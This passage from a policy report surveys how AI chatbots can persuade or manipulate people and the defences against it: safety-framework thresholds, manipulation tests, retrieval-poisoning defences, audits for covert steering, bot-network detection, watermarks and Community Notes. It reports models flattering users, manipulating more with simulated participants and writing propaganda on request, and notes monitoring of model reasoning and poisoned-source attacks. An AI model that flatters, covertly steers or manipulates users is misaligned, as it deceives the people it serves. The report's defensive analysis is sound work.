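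A long-term panel follows the same people for months or years, using regular surveys and perhaps, if they agree, records of their chatbot conversations. It can capture serious harm without causing it, because people are living their ordinary lives. But people choose how much to use a chatbot, so a panel can't easily show whether the chatbot caused the harm. It also reveals harm only after it has happened.

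Withdrawal studies test whether an influence causes an effect by removing the influence instead of adding it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using it for four weeks. Those who stopped became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. A similar study of chatbots would be ethical and informative, but it would miss people too attached to a chatbot to give it up for the money, and a month's break might not reverse a delusion that had taken a year to develop. Volunteers will also become harder to find as more people depend on AI for work.

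| Substitute | What it can measure well | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mild stakes | Whether a conversation causes small, real choices | Responses to fear, love or ruinous loss |
| Simulated users | How a model behaves in thousands of varied conversations | How real people respond, especially over months |
| Long-term panels | Lasting and rare harm in ordinary life | Whether the chatbot caused it |
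| Withdrawal studies | The effect of current use on those willing to stop | Irreversible harm and the most dependent users |

### Simulated people

The cheapest substitute for human participants is a language model playing a person. Researchers can expose it to any attack as often as they like, resetting it to the same state each time. They can also use the system prompt to give it traits such as low self-esteem or a tendency to favour evidence for what it already believes, as in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*.

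But a model may act out a stereotype of low self-esteem that doesn't match how people with low self-esteem behave. In research on humans, people with moderate self-esteem are the easiest to persuade, so a faithful simulation should show the same pattern. If the model became steadily easier to persuade as its simulated self-esteem fell, it would be following the stereotype.

Akbulut and colleagues compared how Gemini behaved in conversations about public policy with real and simulated participants. It used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants, whether or not it was instructed to, probably because they interacted with it differently. A developer who relied on simulation would have overestimated how often this model manipulates people. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulated participants would have changed their minds as real ones did, and changes of mind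 are harder to imitate than conversation.

The best evidence that a simulation can capture human weaknesses comes from much simpler tasks. The adversary that Dezfouli and his colleagues trained on simulated people also worked on real ones. But their simulation learned from thousands of recorded choices between two options, and there is no comparable record of how people come to trust a chatbot over a year. For now, researchers can use simulated users to find suspicious behaviour to test on people, but the simulations are poor evidence of how much harm that behaviour would do.

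Dezfouli's result also shows why better simulations could be dangerous. Anyone who can accurately predict how people will respond to an AI can train an AI to get the response they want. An evaluation good enough to detect dangerous persuasion could therefore also be used to train an AI to persuade people in dangerous ways.

Supporters of simulated testing reply that the simulated person only has to be realistic enough to make the model behave as it would with a real user. It doesn't have to reproduce the long-term effects on that user. An unscrupulous company could still use the simulation to look for replies that produce a desired short-term response, but a company with millions of users can already learn which replies work from those users, so the simulation would help it very little. An independent evaluator with no users would gain a way to compare many models under identical conditions.

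This is a good reply for large developers. It is weaker for covert operators, who can download a capable model but lack measured conversations with real people to train it on. A public simulator that accurately predicted changes in belief would substitute for those conversations. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing simulations that only draw out a model's behaviour and restricting access to any that predict how much a person's beliefs will change.

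## Defences in AI models and at their developers

A developer can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it, train it to refuse some tasks, watch for misuse and shape which sources it relies on. One company can apply these defences to hundreds of millions of users at once. They work best when the influence comes through the company's own chatbot, and worst against a covert operator who only needs text and can get it from another model.

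### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can run automated tests cheaply on every new version of a model. Among those that Akbulut and colleagues list, DarkBench tests for flattery and tricks that keep users talking, and PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. These tests score only what the model writes, and in the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, manipulative wording did not reliably predict changed minds. Google DeepMind therefore also runs trials with people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation as one of the four main risk domains.

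The right response to a bad test result depends on what went wrong. If a model manipulates people without being told to, the developer should retrain it before release, because the fault could affect any user. If it manipulates people only when instructed, the developer can train it to refuse and watch for customers who give such instructions. The hardest case is a model that changes many minds with honest arguments, since training it to argue badly would also make it worse at explaining why someone should stop smoking. The developer could instead restrict certain uses, such as mass political messaging, or require customers to name the sponsor of their messages. After any fix, the developer should repeat the test on new people.

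### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause more harm, on a severe scale, than would occur without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

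Staff set an alert level below the threshold to warn them that a model may be approaching it. If a model reaches the alert level, they assess the risk and write a response plan, though they may just raise the alert level if they judge the danger still distant. If a model reaches the threshold, they develop safeguards such as further training, monitoring and user verification, then test whether attackers could get around these safeguards. They also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the model's external release.

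The threshold has no numerical value, and a persuasion experiment alone isn't enough to set one. Suppose a test finds that 5 more people in every 100 choose a bad investment after talking with a model, and that each of them loses $500. The average loss is $25 per conversation, so a fraudster would need 40 million conversations to cause $1 billion in losses. The experiment measures how many more people choose the bad investment, but not whether a fraudster could find 40 million people willing to talk to the model.

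Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer followed the same rule, each could justify its release by pointing to the others.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the framework's new version but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement. Google DeepMind doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It has also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none for manipulation. Small shifts in many people's beliefs could therefore go unaddressed unless together they amounted to severe harm.

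Axios asked Google what it was doing to limit the danger, and a representative pointed to continued tracking and a new set of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Those can reveal a problem, but Google would still need effective safeguards.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. The first version had included persuasion as a category. As Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, its highest level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

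Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models, bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

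This reasoning is partly convincing, because attitude scores don't closely track severe harm and most of the persuasion researchers measure fades within months. But a definition based on deaths and dollars gives almost no weight to a manipulated election, which might be very hard to reverse even if it caused no deaths or financial losses. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI still has its own responsibility even though society also needs to respond. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

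Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in the European Union and California. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sets capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. For manipulation, it considers monitoring models after release better than testing them beforehand.

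| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the safety framework | Exploratory threshold since September 2025 | Removed from the tracked categories in April 2025, listed in a separate legal framework since May 2026 |
| Main check | Experiments with people before release | Monitoring and investigations after release |
| Response to a dangerous model | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval | No capability level set for manipulation |
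| Main reason | Misuse could cause harm on a severe scale | Persuasion doesn't fit the tracking criteria, and many solutions lie outside the model |

OpenAI's approach is better suited to countering covert operators, whose success depends largely on the audience they can find after a model's release. It is weaker when there is no suspicious account to find, as when a model flatters a lonely user, and it can't work for models that people run on their own computers, two of which OpenAI released in August 2025. Under Google DeepMind's approach, the company must at least measure something before release, and a sensible policy would combine the two approaches.

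OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework again. Its reasons concerned cyberattacks, alignment and containment, and it did not mention persuasion.

### Rules and training against manipulation and flattery

Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids using the company's products to manipulate political views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument.

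A written rule has little effect until the developer trains the model to follow it. In one common method, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and people or another model score them against the rule. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. To reduce flattery, a developer could submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. If the model gives the essay 8 out of 10 when it is the user's and 5 when it is the rival's, the 3-point difference measures its flattery, and training can reward replies that shrink the difference. Rewarding criticism instead would make the model harsh to everyone without making it more honest.

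The scoring can itself teach a model to manipulate. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, because people often like being agreed with. A rule can also conflict with the instructions of a paying customer, such as the industry association that wants only favourable facts about its tax. Velez and colleagues ran their covert campaign for eight weeks on widely available models, so existing training evidently doesn't always prevent such campaigns. A developer could train its model to tell users when it has instructions to argue for one side, which would still allow open advocacy.

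Training should also cover a model's statements to its overseers. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it was training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. It also uses automated monitors, rather than relying on the models' own accounts, to examine a model's internal activity, available reasoning and use of tools during higher-risk work. The monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the model does. They give overseers some of the independent evidence they would need if a model tried to win them over.

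### Refusals and account bans

Models could also refuse to write propaganda. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tests whether models try to persuade people when asked, regardless of whether they succeed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful topics. In the retest, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse. Developers can therefore reduce compliance, but a propagandist refused by one model may be able to switch to another.

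Refusal works best where almost any attempt to persuade would be harmful, such as recruitment for a terrorist group. It works badly for ordinary politics, because a campaign volunteer and a covert operator might make the same request, such as five short comments against data centres. A model could not then refuse to help the operator without also blocking the volunteer's legitimate political activity.

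An account's history often reveals more than any single request. The operators who wrote about data centres also asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports on their work. When they find such evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts and publish reports that platforms and other developers can use to find the rest of the operation. But a banned operator can open a new account or switch models, and other operators can learn from the published reports what to hide. Investigators at these companies are also poorly placed to expose covert steering by their own employer.

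### Models outside any developer's control

The most serious limit on these defences is that people can download capable models. Anyone with a model's weights can run it privately and retrain it, and no company sees their conversations or can close their account. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards.

An operator wouldn't need a very large model to persuade people. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, post-training made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a commercial version of GPT-4o, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive. If these results hold for newer models, keeping the most advanced ones from an operator would reduce persuasion only slightly.

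The operator still needs data from measured conversations to train the model well, and people to read what it writes. Developers can't do much about either from inside their own products, but they have far more control over what their chatbots tell people who already use them.

### Keeping poisoned sources out of answers

If a chatbot repeats a planted story, making the model more robust directly protects the user. The engineers' formula fits this case much better than it fits a person, because the input is the set of pages the model finds, the attacker's change is a page written to mislead it, and a factual question usually has a correct answer.

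The first step is source selection. A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into search terms and reads some of the results. The developer can favour sites with a record of accurate reporting and exclude known propaganda networks. Exclusion lists are always somewhat out of date, because a network's operator can register another domain in minutes. Favouring established sites helps against new domains, but it can make the chatbot skip a small local newspaper that reported a story first.

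The next defence is to cross-check claims across sites, counting copies of a report only once. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a typical site is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If two of the three merely copied the first, the odds are only even. A chatbot would overestimate the odds in this way if it mistook the Pravda network's copies for independent reports. Software can easily find near-identical articles, but AI can reword each copy, so the chatbot may have to trace a claim to its original source.

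*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence with a provable guarantee, in which the model answers from each retrieved page separately and then combines the answers. In a simplified version with ten pages, if seven genuine pages lead to the same answer, an attacker who controls the other three can't outvote them. The guarantee holds only if the number of poisoned pages is limited. It fails in a data void, where the attacker wrote most of what exists on a subject, and the chatbot should then reply that it has found no reliable confirmation.

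The last step is citation, which lets the user check a claim by following a link. But most people would not learn of the Israeli government's role from the name "Hanover Institute", so a useful citation would include the sponsor's disclosure from the cited page. Mator and colleagues distinguish informational, semantic and stylistic threats from chatbots' output, and checking sources mainly addresses the informational kind. For example, a chatbot can cite a cost correctly and still mislead the user by calling it "just $8,900".

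Stories that enter a model through its training data are harder to remove, because the developer may not know which documents shaped an answer. Rickli and Knappe recommend national or in-house models trained on verified data. This would reduce exposure to planted stories, but someone has to decide what counts as verified, and a government that controlled the data could steer the model.

### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

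Audits have produced very different figures for how often chatbots repeat disinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

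Alyukov and his co-authors criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts and for using many that invited a false answer. They also argued that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are missing, so a citation doesn't prove that anyone has manipulated the model. Their evidence supports this, though someone trying to plant false sources would also look for topics that lack good ones.

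The wording of prompts affects how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. In *Talking Points* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. About 18 per cent of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was a little over a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for those that asked for material to support a pro-Russian claim. Both figures can be correct, but only the one for neutral questions estimates what an ordinary user would see. None of these figures is the share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda, since most people ask about other things.

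Error rates are hard to compare over time when chatbots change how often they refuse to answer. In NewsGuard's wider audits of false claims in the news, chatbots repeated the claims in 18 per cent of responses in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero, while correct rebuttals rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26 to 35 per cent, so they became less reliable, but by less than the overall figures suggest.

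The 2026 cases involving the Hanover Institute and James Talarico show that chatbots still repeat planted material, but not how often. An audit to measure the rate would publish its questions, include neutral ones, ask each one many times and report citations separately from endorsements. It would also include true stories, to detect chatbots that reject everything.

### Auditing a chatbot for covert steering

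Outsiders can look for covert steering by asking a chatbot the same political questions over a long period. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They varied the wording and the details given about the user, and tracked how answers changed over time, including when developers updated the models.

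An auditor can detect a change in a chatbot's answers about a tax without knowing which opinion of the tax is right. Suppose the auditor asks the same question 400 times each week, and half the answers usually favour the tax. If that share jumped by 10 percentage points the next week, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would detect the change about four times in five. But an auditor who tracked 100 questions this way would also get about five false alarms a week, and would need to repeat the flagged questions before accusing anyone.

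A real change might have an innocent cause, such as news about the tax or a new version of the model. Comparing several chatbots helps, because news should affect most of them, while a secret instruction would probably affect only one. The auditor could then ask the developer to explain the difference and publish its system prompt. A slant that existed before the first audit would not appear as a change, but the comparison might reveal it.

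Direct questions can also miss steering in conversations about other topics. The covert assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues raised basic income in conversations that often began with something else. At the rate they recorded, an auditor would see this about 34 times in 1,000 similar conversations and could compare that frequency with other assistants'. Auditors therefore need to ask ordinary questions about jobs and household bills as well as political ones. Their accounts should also look ordinary, since a developer could avoid steering known auditors or steer only certain users. Collecting real conversations from users who agree to share them would make such evasion harder.

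### A shared register of manipulation techniques

Security engineers report flaws to a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which numbers each one so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Ginis and Klein propose a similar register of known manipulation techniques, and want models tested for flattery and persuasive power before developers release them widely. They model their proposals on Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and dozens of organisations used an unreleased AI to find software flaws before attackers could. Anthropic had not specifically trained that AI for hacking, and Ginis and Klein argue that skill at influencing people could emerge in the same unplanned way.

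An entry might describe a technique, the people on whom researchers tested it, the size of its effect and any defence that worked. This would help developers run the same tests instead of each inventing their own. But the effect of an appeal to guilt varies with the person, the country and the subject, whereas engineers can usually reproduce a software flaw on every copy of a program. Some entries would also describe techniques that honest speakers use. Publishing an effective new technique might help fraudsters first, because nobody can fix the weakness in people beforehand, as a company can fix a flaw in its program before the details become public.

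Yin and Heng plan something narrower, an inventory of AI product features that someone could abuse. An entry might describe a chatbot that lets a business hide its sponsorship, or one that agrees with users more as a conversation goes on. A product's owner can change such features, and testers can check whether the change worked. The inventory would not cover models that operators run privately, but it would give outsiders a specific fault to raise with a named company.

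## Defences on platforms and in public institutions

An operator who writes propaganda where no AI developer can see it still has to reach readers, usually on someone else's platform. The platform can look for accounts that work together, check where a picture came from, ask for proof that an account belongs to a person, or let readers add context to a post. Governments can require some of these checks and investigate operations that platforms miss.

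### Finding accounts that work together

A fake account can look ordinary on its own, so investigators compare accounts. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online deception, describes the usual method, in which investigators list what each account did, such as the links it posted and when it was active. They connect any two accounts that did unusually many of the same things, then look for tightly connected groups. The method depends on genuine users behaving somewhat differently from one another.

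Accounts that post a lot have many matching posts by chance. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two accounts' total post counts. Two small accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2, while two news services with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches score 0.05.

They tested several detectors on Telegram, a messaging service where "channels" broadcast to subscribers. They combined real messages from up to 195 channels, many of which covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, with 5 to 20 campaign channels of their own. An AI wrote the campaign channels' posts. Most were ordinary, but a few promoted a fictional story. The table gives the chance that a detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

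| Signal | Careless campaign | Score | Careful campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same words | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own rewording | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One a day, with vaguer claims | 0.87 to 0.94 |

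An operator with a language model can easily reword posts and stagger them. Comparing the meaning of posts was much more robust, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But the scores in the last row overstate the detector's usefulness. Against the quietest campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

Such results are common when a detector's target is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a platform's 100,000 accounts are covert, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of genuine accounts. It will flag 950 covert accounts and 1,980 genuine ones, or about two genuine accounts for each covert one. If only one account in a thousand were covert, it would flag about 21 genuine accounts for each covert one.

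The detector in this example is also better than the real ones were against quiet campaigns. The meaning detector had to flag 16.6 per cent of genuine channels to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest Telegram campaign. At those rates, the platform with 100,000 accounts would flag about 20 genuine accounts for each covert one. A platform should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate an account, not to suspend it. A second test as good as the one in the example would cut the 1,980 mistakes to about 40, but only if the two tests made unrelated errors. Their errors will often be related, because a channel that mostly relays news agencies will look coordinated in both.

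The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. In the hardest campaign, the meaning detector wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording during the Iran–Israel war, however, flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little, but suspending accounts based on either detector would have silenced one side more than the other.

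Operators can reword their posts more easily than they can disguise the software they post with. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied the apps behind 43 operations that Twitter had taken down between 2018 and 2021. One family of 48 apps with nearly identical names served a dozen apparently unrelated campaigns, probably because someone was renting the apps out. Adding information about the apps to a detector improved it modestly but consistently. Twitter, now X, no longer gives outsiders this data, so independent researchers can't repeat the analysis on current campaigns.

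### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask users to prove that they are people, rather than search for fake accounts. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this in 2024. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and the person's phone then stores a secret key. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same on that website but differs on every other. The website can therefore limit each person to one account without learning their name or tracking them on other sites.

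This would make large networks of fake accounts more expensive. The Istanbul company that sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts would have to borrow or buy a thousand people's credentials. At $20 each, they would cost $20,000, which a political client might well pay. The credential also wouldn't stop its holder from posting AI-written text or affect invented news sites. People without documents or a suitable phone could lose access, and dissidents would have to trust that the issuer could not identify them.

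Adoption of these credentials is still low. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises. It had enrolled about 12 million people by May 2025, when Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Badges that look like proof of identity but aren't can do harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the blue tick that others took as a sign of a verified identity.

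### Signed records and watermarks

Platforms can also check where a picture or video came from. Under the C2PA standard, which many camera makers and AI companies support, the device or program that makes a file attaches a record of how it did so. It computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if someone has altered the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and a missing record doesn't show whether a file is genuine, because most files never had one.

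A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying. In a simple version for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. A person who doesn't know the key will pick about 100 favoured words in every 200. If the model picks 140, the text stands out, because only about one 200-word human text in 100 million would contain that many by chance.

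The watermark signal weakens quickly when someone edits the text. If an operator has another model replace half of the words, the expected count of favoured words drops to 120, which about one human text in 350 would reach. A platform that flagged posts at that threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human posts of that length. Short comments can't be tested reliably even without editing. In a 20-word comment, the same model would pick about 14 favoured words, but about one human comment in 17 would contain at least that many. An operator can also run a model that adds no watermark.

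Platforms don't yet make full use of machine-readable signs that a file was made with AI. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools that September and uploaded them to every platform that accepted the format. Fifteen of the files carried such signs, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
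|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the metadata was gone, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own signals. Someone who reposted a file elsewhere would therefore often be sharing it without the metadata that the next platform might check for.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by hand, most of them found through searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes. The researchers couldn't be certain by eye which posts were AI-made, and the sample doesn't represent everything people see. In the upload test, they knew the origin of every file, and platforms still missed more than a third.

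### Why "AI-made" does not mean "false"

Even perfect labels would describe only how content was made, and readers most need to know whether it is true or manipulative. The video that set off violence in India in 2013 was real footage with a false caption, so a provenance check could have confirmed that it came from a camera. Conversely, an accurate article about flood defences may use an AI-made illustration. The five facts in favour of the tax are true but one-sided whether a person or a model selected them.

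Readers nonetheless tend to treat the label as a verdict on truth. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts with pictures. Half the claims were true, and half the pictures were made by AI. Labels helped people correctly reject slightly more of the false claims that had AI-made pictures, 84.9 per cent compared with 82.1 per cent without labels.

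But people who saw labels also became less willing to believe true claims with AI-made pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Their overall discernment fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41. Research on warnings has found the same side effect, known as the implied truth effect, in which items without a warning gain credibility. It persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Platforms label a third of deepfakes, so the other two thirds might seem more credible as a result.

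Labelling a written argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone believed the label. The experiment dates from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

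Readers may respond more to a stated motive than to an AI label, since disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. Platforms could also label content by its potential to mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which AI labels and labels about potential harm both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the harm labels, alone or combined with the AI label, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. Labelling content this way requires someone to decide what is misleading, which is harder and more contentious than detecting a watermark.

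### Notes written by the crowd

X gives that decision to its users. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority would let the larger political side win, so the software looks for agreement across sides. At its core is a model of each rating:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

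The software estimates every term from past ratings. When a note appeals only to people with one viewpoint, the last term accounts for their approval and the helpfulness term stays low. X shows the note to everyone only if the helpfulness term is high, which normally requires approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

Posts spread more slowly once a note appears on them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) followed 237,677 posts with notes and compared the change in reposting after the note became visible with the change expected without it. Notes reduced spread by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete their posts. Another analysis, cited by X's team, found a 46 per cent drop in reposts.

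Most notes appear too late to prevent much of a post's spread. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appears, while a post typically gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting halved every 6.25 hours, about 13 per cent of reposts would remain when the note appeared. Preventing 62 per cent of those would cut total reposts by only about 8 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because real posts can spread for longer than this assumes and some notes appear much sooner.

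Many Community Notes on X never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10 per cent of them and later withdrew 30.2 per cent of those displayed as ratings changed. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), posts that are harder to check are less likely to get a note. Attackers can also become raters, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a small share of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from ever appearing.

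AI has increased the supply of Community Notes on X. The platform has let approved AI programs propose notes since September 2025, and a year later the number of helpful notes displayed each day had risen by 86 per cent. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe their company's program, which wrote 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but their time is now the main constraint. Arora and colleagues calculate that the number of notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent.

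Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a handful of bots and their operators now do work meant for a community. It adds that the bots' design influences which languages and topics get notes. The company's program also relies on versions of Grok, the chatbot that brought up "white genocide" after someone secretly changed its instructions. Raters could reject slanted notes, but only among those the program proposes.

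Reusing notes would save some of the raters' time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a rival platform. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note already existed. However, their software for attaching old notes to new posts was right only 72.6 per cent of the time. Public notes also cannot cover the chatbot with a hidden sponsor, because its replies are private.

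### What EU law requires

The EU has made part of this system compulsory. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. Organisations must visibly disclose the use of AI when they make deepfakes or publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Exceptions include text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

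These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Suppliers that break that rule now risk a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, offers voluntary guidance on how to comply. Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

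The Act doesn't require platforms to show readers a label. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to elections, public debate and health. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do this, but doesn't make it mandatory. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose deepfakes either, and these users may account for much of what appears on social media.

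Sponsorship disclosure, an older kind of rule, may matter more for hidden influence. Since October 2025, EU law has required political advertisements to show who paid for them. Its definition of such advertising is broad enough that it might cover an industry association that pays for slanted chatbot answers about a proposed tax, though the law is untested on chatbots. The voter would then learn who the sponsor was, which would be more useful than a reminder that she was talking to a machine. Someone still has to find covert operators, who will ignore all these rules.

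### Public bodies that look for foreign influence

In 2021, France gave that job to VIGINUM, an agency within the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. It studies publicly available posts for signs that a foreign actor is spreading misleading claims by artificial means, on a scale that threatens the country's basic interests. It can publish its findings and alert platforms, but can't remove anything. VIGINUM exposed the network of sites now known as Pravda in February 2024 and published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516 in May 2025.

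Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, founded in 2022, identifies and counters misleading influence by foreign powers, and trains officials and journalists to recognise it. Its remit doesn't include judging Swedes' own opinions. Sweden also teaches the public to compare sources through a handbook called *Don't Be Fooled*, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy recommends as an example.

In November 2025, the European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield, a plan to coordinate such defences. It proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states could voluntarily share warnings, along with a network of fact-checkers and a procedure for responding to large operations. The plan is mostly about cooperation and gives the centre no power over what people publish.

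The United States, by contrast, cut back its defences against foreign influence in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said had spent public money on silencing Americans. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced that she would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

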